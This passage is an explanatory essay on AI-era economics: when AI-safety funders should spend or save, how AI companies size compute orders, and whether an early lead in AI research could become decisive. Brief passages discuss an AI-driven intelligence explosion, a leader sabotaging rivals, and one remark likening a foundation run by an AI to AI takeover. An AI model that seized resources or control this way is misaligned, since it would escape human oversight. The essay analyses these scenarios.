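Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model that case. A single funder controls all the money meant for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year it divides the money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. If M is money, r the rate at which it grows, and x_R and x_I the spending on research and influence, then

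dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I.

Spending builds up a stock of research, R, and a stock of influence, I. With Cook's central guesses,

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25I.

The exponents on spending make returns diminish steeply. Doubling research spending in a year produces only 23 percent more new research, so a funder can't save everything and catch up at the end. Research goes out of date at 3 percent a year. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies a funder knows may fall behind others. Influence also gets more expensive as more people compete for it, which c(t) represents. Cook guesses that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2 percent as much.

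Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, and the chance of success if AGI arrives is an S-shaped function of it,

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and l fixes how steep the curve is. The same improvement that takes the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent would take it from 50 to 67 percent. A funder near the bottom of the curve therefore has a reason to save until it can afford to climb the steep part, while a funder already near the middle has a reason to spend.

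The funder does not know when AGI will come. It chooses the spending schedule that maximises

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t, and d is a discount rate for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Cook set d at 2 percent, so that success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as success in 2022.

Cook and Corlouer's model also has an optional late warning, when the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is and can spend part of its remaining money. The main results leave this out. With six months' warning and a tenth of the money spent in that time, the value of the best plan rises by 36 percent. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, it rises by 56 percent. In their runs, the warning also increased spending beforehand, although one might expect it to be a reason to save.

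These are the average yearly shares of capital that the model would spend between 2022 and 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was spending at most 3 percent a year at the time. Because of the S-curve, a problem's difficulty can favor either spending now or saving, depending on when AGI arrives. If the problem is hard and AGI is near, the funder has no time to save and spends everything it can, but if AGI is far off, saving for the steep part of the curve makes sense.

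A higher discount rate favors spending more now. The authors consider rates from 0.5 to 5 percent plausible. At 0.5 percent, the best strategy in their model is sometimes to save even when AGI is likely by 2030, if safety is hard and research can replace influence. If influence is hard to replace and quickly becomes more expensive, the best strategy can be to spend fast even when the median forecast for AGI is 2050.

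How much the spending schedule matters depends on how hard the problem is and when AI is expected to arrive. With medium difficulty and a median arrival date of 2030, the best plan does 39 percent better than spending 2 percent a year on research and 2 percent on influence. With a hard problem and a median of 2050, it does only about 1.6 percent better, so people who expect those conditions can nearly ignore the question.

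Several inputs are now badly out of date. The starting pot of $4 billion came from an estimate that the whole effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, more than half of it Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of publication. In the model, the community's money also grows at 20 percent a year, slowing to 8.5 percent within ten years, and the central arrival date of 2040 matched a crowd forecast from October 2022. Since then, many forecasters have moved to much earlier dates, and the amount of money that might become available has multiplied. Estimates of what might eventually go to AI safety run from about $40 billion to $100 billion. The field's charities spend about $1 billion a year, or 1 to 2.5 percent of that amount, which is much the same rate as in 2022, though most of the owners can't yet sell their shares.

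Both changes favour faster spending in the model. With ten times the starting money, the best plan had a much higher spending rate, and the discounted chance of success rose from 32 to 67 percent. But the model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admits thinking about some of them for only five minutes. The authors consider the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out safety research funded by others.

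Michael Dickens built a simpler model in which the optimal spending rates are much lower. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on research, and humanity survives if the total passes some unknown threshold before AGI arrives. With a median arrival date of 2050, spending peaks at 3 percent of capital a year. The peak rises only to 5 percent if the median is ten years away, and if the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years.

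Some of the gap comes from an assumption that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which removes the penalty for spending late. More of it probably comes from the value given to money left over after a friendly AGI arrives. In Dickens's model, that money still does good, in proportion to its logarithm. An earlier draft gave it no value, and the share spent each decade was much larger, in some conditions 100%. The 2026 argument also depends on what money can do once powerful AI exists.

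### MacAskill's case for waiting

In the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson make the case for waiting. They argue that philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously should expect to multiply their money by roughly 10 to 100, because the market has not priced it in. They think most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, and they reject the idea that AGI is a deadline for spending.

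The choice depends largely on what money could buy later. Today a charity that wants to grow has to find and train people, which takes years. If AI systems could fully replace human workers, a funder could hire the equivalent of a thousand researchers overnight and direct them to problems the market neglects. MacAskill and Davidson suggest biodefence, information security and AI interpretability, along with fields that need little more than thought, such as population ethics. They also expect a period of philanthropic bargains, when prices have shifted and large institutions haven't yet adapted.

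Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued nearly the opposite, that a mispriced market is a reason to borrow and spend now. Borrowing is right if money loses its use when transformative AI arrives, but investing is right if money becomes more useful for a few crucial years.

The upper end of the returns is hard to believe for anyone who starts investing now. Anthropic's valuation did rise nearly fourfold in nine months, from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing in November. But a further hundredfold rise would make the company worth $150 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. A donor might still get a hundredfold return if economic growth exploded, or by using risky options to magnify the gains, but G would then be large in precisely the worlds where everything else had changed too.

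Forethought acknowledges several problems with waiting. New money may crowd out a donor who waits, overspending may attract grifters, and a richer world may have worse opportunities for giving. Donors may also become more selfish, so MacAskill and Davidson suggest giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can put everything into the best opportunity available today without exhausting it. MacAskill's broader worry is that learning to give well at scale might depend on slow, real-world experience that no amount of AI labour could speed up.

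At the end of November, Forethought's *William MacAskill* page listed no written version of the argument. The latest article on it dated from June.

### Whether other donors' money grows as well

MacAskill wrote in a draft that a large donor might give 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply written for Manifund, an organisation that funds charitable projects, Carol N (2026) thinks the share should be 30 to 50 percent. On a budget of $1 billion, that would be $300 million to $500 million instead of $50 million.

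The main reason to give now is that the other donors who care about AI already own AI shares. Carol N imagines someone who could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding. If they wait until their money grows tenfold to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are expected to give will have grown tenfold too, to $1 trillion. The donor will then provide about 1 percent of the total. If impact depends on share of funding, giving now does 50 times as much good. The growth rate makes no difference, since a hundredfold rise would also leave the donor with 1 percent.

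Measuring by share of funding is demanding because it assumes that money loses value as fast as the 1/x rule allows. Suppose instead that quadrupling total spending only halves the value of the next dollar, perhaps because AI labour can use nearly any amount. In the same example, waiting then scores about 0.45 on the break-even test with tenfold growth and about 1.4 with hundredfold growth. So even on assumptions generous to waiting, Carol N's objection holds against MacAskill's lower figure, but not necessarily against the higher one.

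Before the listing, Jeff Kaufman, who runs a pandemic-detection project, made a similar argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from others that year and $10 million the next. A further $100,000 might make up 9 percent of the first year's budget but only 1 percent of the second's, so the money would have to grow about ninefold in a year to be worth keeping. Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold over the following year. Both arguments also depend on the other donors giving. Some readers replied to Kaufman that few young people give away sudden wealth, whatever they had planned.

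The sums are now much larger than Kaufman expected. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of Anthropic money:

- The company has put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion four days after the listing. It has announced no timetable for giving the money away.
- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and the company would add roughly $53 billion in matching gifts, at a price of $95 a share.
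- The seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders can revoke them.

The first two together came to about $156 billion the day after the listing was priced and $144 billion by the following Monday. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* explains that most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November.

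Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that AI wealth would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, a figure that Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* repeats. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* quotes the breakdown as $220 billion in the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees. Ransohoff assumed the owners would spend 10 percent a year, or $37 billion. According to a speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, wealthy Americans have given 1 to 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield about $4 billion to $6 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since the lower rate describes private fortunes and much of this money is already in charitable hands, where 5 to 9 percent is more usual.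 Still, the OpenAI Foundation planned to give away less than 1 percent of its value in 2026.

Much of the money will also go to causes other than AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of July, donors connected to AI had given about $40 million that year to improve the lives of farmed animals. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that global development alone could use $50 billion a year effectively. Each additional dollar for global health may therefore lose value only slowly, whereas AI safety charities are small enough for a few billion dollars to transform them. The crowding argument is strongest for AI safety, and it holds there even if the new donors give only a few percent a year.

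### Whether money still matters by then

A commenter on Carol N's post quotes Zvi Mowshowitz calling MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz argues that by the time the money is paid out, either people will be dead or the struggle will be lost, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. Investing in AI companies might also speed up the danger. This concern has some force when a company is raising money, as Anthropic did with the $81.3 billion from its listing, but much less when one investor buys shares from another.

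The risk of disaster alone doesn't show that philanthropists should spend now. A 50% chance that everyone dies before the money is spent would only halve its expected value, and tenfold growth would more than make up for that. Mowshowitz's argument also depends on the claim that money will achieve little in worlds where people survive. Carol N suggests that the disagreement over this claim is about values. If most surviving futures fall far short of the best one, as MacAskill assumes, money that improved a surviving future could be worth more than money that prevented extinction. How to improve that future may also become clearer during the intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks survival is most of what matters has much less reason to wait.

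Carol N argues that people should spend while they still have some power. MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually leave the running of a foundation to an aligned AI, but to Carol N, giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars and asking it to solve alignment sounds much like letting AI take over. Cook and Corlouer's model partly supports spending early. In the model, influence fades quickly and becomes up to 50 times as expensive, but research keeps most of its value for years. Some opportunities to buy influence also have fixed dates, such as the 2026 American elections, on which Carol N expects about $20 billion to be spent.

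Organisations also take time to grow. They need to find out what works and earn officials' trust, and donors need practice at judging them. According to KSL, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for larger donations, including by building a supply chain for the mobile phones recipients need. Similarly, a safety organisation that starts in 2027 could use far more money in 2029 than one that doesn't yet exist.

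MacAskill largely agrees with this. He distinguishes ordinary giving from spending that prepares donors to give more, and faster, during the intelligence explosion, and thinks the second kind often looks best. He estimates that today's good opportunities amount to perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Carol N replies that ordinary grants already provide this preparation, since they create organisations and teach donors what works. If that is right, some of the difference between 5 percent and 30 percent comes from classifying the same spending differently.

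The rest of the answer depends on how many good uses there are for money now. If funds doubled every year, setting aside about $2 billion today would pay for $1 billion a year for eight years. Nearly all of a possible $40 billion to $100 billion would be left for later, even if the field's charities grew several times over. People who want to spend faster therefore have to find new uses for the money, and AI labour for safety research is one of the few that could absorb tens of billions. That labour will become much more useful as AI improves, so much of the money may be spent late whichever side is right.

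But this doesn't mean that every donor should wait. Anthropic's employees and founders have to wait for now because they can't sell their shares. A donor with cash can spend early and expect them to fund the later years, much as the impatient funder in Trammell's model relies on the patient one. That would be a reason to give before spring 2027, especially to organisations that need a year or two to grow.

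The exception is work that AI wealth should not or cannot pay for. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, to stay impartial. Groups that campaign to pause AI are also unlikely to get much from people whose fortunes depend on it. The Anthropic money hardly competes with other donations to these groups, so a donor who supports them has less reason to hurry and more reason to keep some money in reserve.

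## How AI companies decide how much computing power to buy

An AI company can go bankrupt if it misjudges when AI will arrive and orders data centres accordingly, whereas a donor who makes the same mistake wastes some opportunities. Amodei gave an example in his February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To prepare, the company would have to order $1 trillion of computing power a year well in advance, committing it to about $5 trillion over five years. Amodei said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

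This probably overstates the danger of a small miss, since investors might well lend to a company whose revenue had risen eightyfold in two years. Amodei's other examples are more convincing. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, it would reach $100 billion, a tenth of the bill. The faster a company expects to grow, the more revenue it loses from a one-year delay.

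Patel objected that anyone who expected a "country of geniuses" would buy all the computing power they could. If customers were slow to adopt the AI, he argued, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei answered that research spending has steeply diminishing returns, so spending $1 trillion a year might achieve little more than spending $300 billion. Patel thought the difference would matter a great deal if a competitor was spending the trillion.

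Amodei also estimated that the industry as a whole would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that this amount would roughly triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. The industry can therefore buy as much computing power as short timelines imply, even though no single company stakes its survival on them.

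### The stocking model

Shops face a simpler version of this problem when they order goods that will soon be worthless. Operations researchers call it the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must choose in the morning how many newspapers to stock. Let u be the cost of being one unit short and o the cost of having one unit too many. If F(q) is the probability that demand turns out to be at most q, the next unit sells with probability 1 − F(q) and goes to waste with probability F(q). The seller should keep buying until the expected gain and loss are equal, which happens when

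F(q) = u / (u + o).

If a dollar of computing power earns 50 cents of profit when customers use it and loses the whole dollar when they don't, the company should buy enough to meet demand at the 33rd percentile of its forecast (0.5 / 1.5). It should then expect to run short two times out of three.

A company can expect transformative AI soon and still buy far less computing power than that forecast implies. Suppose it sees a 60 percent chance that an AI boom comes on time and customers want $1 trillion of computing power in the year it is planning for, and a 40 percent chance that the boom comes late and they want only $100 billion. Buying $1 trillion earns $500 billion if the boom comes on time and loses $850 billion if it comes late, for an expected loss of $40 billion. Buying $100 billion earns $50 billion either way. The company should buy the smaller amount unless it is more than two-thirds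 sure that the boom will come on time.

The percentile changes with the two costs. These examples are invented, apart from the basic case:

| Situation | Cost of being a dollar short | Cost of a spare dollar | Buy up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33rd percentile |
| Spare capacity is worth 40 cents for research | $0.50 | $0.60 | 45th percentile |
| Someone else bears half the loss | $0.50 | $0.50 | 50th percentile |
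| Turning customers away also costs $1 of future profit | $1.50 | $1.00 | 60th percentile |

AI companies can use the same chips to serve customers or train new models. In Amodei's illustration, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the company makes a loss, but it can use more of its computing power for research and gets better models. Amodei concludes that AI companies make profits mainly when they have underestimated demand.

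### Ruin, rivals and guarantees

Bankruptcy is hard to fit into this table because it depends on the total loss and also destroys future business. The company choosing between $1 trillion and $100 billion would go bankrupt if investors refused to cover a loss of $850 billion. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its listing, its owners would lose the full $1.5 trillion. They should then be at least 77.5 percent sure of the boom, rather than 67 percent, before buying for it.

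If the company is worth only $200 billion, the same reasoning gives 36 percent. Its owners can't lose more than they have, and its lenders and suppliers would bear the rest of the loss. The risk of ruin can therefore make a company with little to lose more reckless, even though it makes a valuable company more careful.

Guarantees also encourage larger orders. In October 2026, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom, to be leased to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* puts Broadcom's maximum liability at about $43 billion if Anthropic fails to pay. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Fortune that such guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders but concentrate it in the wider financial system. A developer that expected a government rescue, perhaps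 for reasons of national security, would have the same incentive to buy more, and taxpayers would bear the loss.

Fear of losing the market also pushes companies to buy more computing power. A company that runs short must limit use, delay new customers or pay more for scarce capacity, as Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* explains. Some of those customers may never come back. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's prospectus states that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to speed up its own research. This makes a shortage look very damaging, though the damage depends on whether an early lead lasts.

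### How Anthropic's orders have turned out

Amodei's growth figures have proved largely accurate. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, which is about ninefold and then twelvefold growth. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $17 billion, 47 percent more than in the second. One more quarter of growth at that pace would bring revenue to an annual rate of about $100 billion, the level Amodei's tenfold trend implied for the end of 2026. But growth of 47 percent a quarter increases revenue only 4.6-fold over a year, rather than tenfold.

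Plausible forecasts still vary widely. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate that Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters would be $194 billion if growth continues at the third quarter's pace, but $82 billion if growth keeps slowing. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Even the lower revenue forecast would cover that amount, although Anthropic has other costs too. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times (*Anthropic reports $567 million loss*). For the coming year, at least, Anthropic's fixed orders seem to be near the low end of its range of demand, as the stocking model recommends.

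The later commitments are riskier. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and many can leave with little or no notice.

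So far, Anthropic has erred by ordering too little computing power. It usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter it had to buy $5 billion more on short notice, at a much higher price. Revenue per dollar of computing power fell from $2.08 to about $1.72. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, though it would have made about $1.4 billion without a $2 billion accounting charge for matching employees' donations. The shortage was expensive but far from ruinous, although nobody outside the company knows how many customers it turned away.

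### The value of waiting

Companies can spread their orders over time. In the earlier example, the company could buy $100 billion of computing power now and order the other $900 billion only if the boom came. If the later order cost 25 percent more, it would still earn a profit of $225 billion. With a 60 percent chance of needing it, the option to buy late is worth $135 billion, far more than the $50 billion from the small order alone. The option becomes worthless if the late price is 50 percent higher, because the extra cost would eliminate the profit.

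The option to buy later also loses most of its value if nobody has capacity to sell. With a one-in-ten chance of finding capacity, the option is worth only $13.5 billion. Late buyers do face this risk. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Amodei told Patel that nobody could produce $10 trillion of computing power for the middle of 2027 at any price.

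Waiting makes most sense for chips, which age quickly. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years, compared with seven to 40 years for its data centres, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. If new chips did the same work for 30 percent less every year, a three-year-old chip would be worth about a third of its original price. A buyer who waits also gets a newer chip. Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it secures buildings and power early but orders chips later, when it knows more about what it needs. About 65 percent of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking, so a similar company could postpone around two-thirds of its spending this way without losing its place in the queue for power.

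Falling AI prices are a weaker reason to delay buying chips than they seem. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Prices fall partly because of better software, which also makes existing chips more productive. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, partly because it was more efficient. A company with old chips also benefits from such improvements, as long as customers respond to lower prices by using more AI.

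Anthropic also has contracts worth up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's computing power, which it can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. At full delivery, the contracts cost about $3.1 billion a month, so Anthropic would owe roughly $9 billion for the notice period. But SpaceX can cancel too, and Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic could lose this capacity before the long-term replacements arrive.

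### Spending across the industry

The largest buyers can survive mistakes that would ruin Anthropic, because they have other profitable businesses. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

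The spending is nonetheless straining the companies' finances. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the investment over 25 years would be more convenient, but that the company could afford its plan.

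OpenAI has less to fall back on than Amazon, so it has more reason to worry about buying computing power a year too early. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion and its operating loss at $20.9 billion. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue that quarter, compared with $1.60 in 2025, although the two measures of loss are not quite the same. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November and had hardly changed in two months.

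### What the GATE model recommends

These amounts are a tiny fraction of the optimum in one economic model. *GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, simulates a world economy that invests in chips, data centres and research. More computing power lets AI do more kinds of work, which raises output, and some of the output pays for more computing power. A benevolent planner divides output between investment and consumption to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption.

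With the default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, because full automation would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, point out that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation were worth that much annually, bringing it forward by six months would be worth about $25 trillion before discounting.

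Potlogea and Ho then tried to explain why actual investment is so much lower. They assumed that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, which hardly changed investment in 2025. They also assumed that investors faced a 50 percent chance that AI could never do more than 30 percent of tasks. Together, these assumptions cut investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. That is still about 20 times the $777 billion in capital spending that Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows for the largest cloud companies in 2026.

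The stocking model suggests that part of the answer is that GATE assumes a planner who can't go bankrupt and who, by default, knows exactly what each investment will achieve. The planner also counts benefits to everybody, whereas a company counts only what customers pay. Potlogea and Ho also mention possible causes such as expected regulation or taxes and the cost of robots for physical work, but say they can't identify the main one.

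The model may also be wrong. By default it predicts that the world economy will grow 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It assumes that AI can eventually replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. Golub, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, criticised its use of a single fixed number for how human and AI labour combine. In its announcement, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advises readers not to treat the results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho still regard them as some evidence that the world invests too little, although they add that this must be weighed against the harms of AI development. Because the model misses actual investment by a factor of 20 or more, it is weak evidence about the right amount, but it does show that current spending isn't absurd for someone who expects full automation soon.

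### Whether investors are too impatient or too hopeful

A fall in a company's share price after it announces more spending doesn't show that investors are impatient, because patient investors would also sell if they thought the money would earn too little. In October 2026, Meta's shares fell 6.1 percent after it raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion, even though its results were good. The reaction looked impatient, and *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that one fund manager told Bloomberg investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex".

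Share prices as a whole suggest that investors have fairly long horizons. In late October, the seven largest American technology companies traded at just under 24 times their expected annual earnings. If those earnings never grew, a buyer would need nearly 24 years to earn back the price. The ratio was down from 33 a year earlier and below its ten-year average of about 29, so the prices don't look like the result of a mania.

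However, reported earnings may make the companies look more profitable than they are. If the four big spenders divide their 2026 investment as Google does, about $475 billion of it will go on servers and networking. That costs $79 billion a year if spread over six years, but $119 billion a year if the equipment is useful for only four. The research firm Gartner estimates that companies may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030 if revenue doesn't justify it, though this is a warning rather than a forecast.

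Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet had a combined order backlog of nearly $1.7 trillion, against planned spending of up to $600 billion in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026). Optimists can point to these orders, but Anthropic alone has promised the three companies about $276 billion. If the backlog includes all of that, nearly a sixth of it depends on one customer that must keep growing quickly to pay.

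Analysts on average don't expect the boom that Amodei described. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart shows the cloud companies' spending levelling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, whereas his industry estimate implies $3 trillion or more in 2029. Long-term interest rates also show little sign that investors expect transformative AI. If it arrives on Amodei's schedule, investors have been too cautious, but if revenue growth stalls first, even the consensus forecast is too high. People who disagree about investors' patience are therefore largely disagreeing about when transformative AI will arrive and how quickly AI will produce revenue.

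## Whether an early lead in AI lasts, and what that implies for racing

Governments and AI companies both fear falling behind for good. This fear rests on the claim that once AI can improve AI, whoever is ahead will pull further ahead. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Amodei as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If so, a lead of a few months around 2028 could shape everything that follows, and even someone with no pure time preference would have good reason to prioritize the next few years.

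### How a small lead could grow

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine AI systems that can do every part of AI research on a fixed number of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more of these AI researchers, who then find further improvements faster. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last.

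Which effect is stronger depends on what Eth and Davidson call r, the number of times the software's capability doubles when total research to date doubles. Each doubling of capability therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so progress slows. Even then, software whose first doubling took a month would improve about 30-fold in ten months. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37 percent less time than the last, and progress accelerates until it reaches physical limits.

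Now suppose that two developers with equal numbers of chips automate their research a month apart, and that software first doubles in a month. The follower goes through exactly the same stages as the leader, one month later. The leader's software is better than the follower's by these factors:

| Months since the leader automated research | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
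| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 35 |

The lead is always one month, but a month represents more and more progress when r is above 1 and less and less when r is below 1. In the last column, the formula predicts infinite progress after about five and a half months, which cannot happen. If physical limits stopped the leader at that point, the follower would reach the same limits a month later. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, for instance by sabotaging the other project or buying up most of the world's chips.

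An advantage in chips lasts longer than a head start. With r at 0.7 and research effort proportional to chips, a developer with twice as many chips as a rival would eventually have software about five times as capable, and would keep that lead for as long as the race went on.

Evidence about r comes from comparing past improvements in software with the growing number of people who worked on them. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. So r may well be above 1, but the number of researchers is a crude measure of how much research was done. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls the evidence suggestive but highly uncertain, and proposes targeted experiments instead of more curve-fitting.

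Research also needs computing power for experiments, and training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson think developers could get around both obstacles, for example with more efficient experiments and shorter training runs. If they can't, the doublings that should take a few days will take much longer, and a one-month lead will matter much less. For now, AI is still far from automating AI research, judging by METR's modest estimates of how much it speeds up that work.

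### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson extends the argument to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two countries both grow at 2 percent a year, the ratio between their outputs never changes. But if AI and robots do all the work, a country can spend its output on more workers, and a larger economy may then grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

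Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Take two blocs that don't trade with each other, one with 60 percent of world output and growing at 6 percent a year, the other with 40 percent and growing at 4 percent.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
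| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger bloc would gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. It must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise everyone else could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would reach about 73 percent.

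No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade might temporarily reduce a country's output to a third. Davidson thinks a government might accept that if its economy were doubling every year or faster, because it would soon make up the loss. He finds it much harder to see how the leading country could stop others from copying its technology. For example, American AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories, so many of the new robots would be built in Germany. Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely version is that America and its allies extend their current chip export controls to keep authoritarian countries behind.

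Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of productive equipment and buildings. If a company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, it would have to double its stock every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year, at which the company would reach only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, since the company would have AI developed by the end of an intelligence explosion.

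RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models a similar contest between a leader and a follower. It runs 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counts the cases where the leader's income became 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. According to the author's article of the same name, this happened in 40 to 60 percent of the combinations. Nearly all of these cases involved an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, but in 82 the leader reached that point by reinvesting its income, mostly in computing power. The median time to reach it was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without one.

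These percentages depend on the ranges of assumptions the author chose to test, so they aren't probabilities. The model also leaves out alliances and military force. The results on timing are more useful. Weak early responses by the follower worked better than strong late ones. Once the leader's income was five times the follower's, the follower could still prevent runaway dominance in over 90 percent of cases by slowing the leader's research and restricting its growth, if the lead came from reinvestment. If the lead came from an intelligence explosion, the same response worked in only 12 percent of cases.

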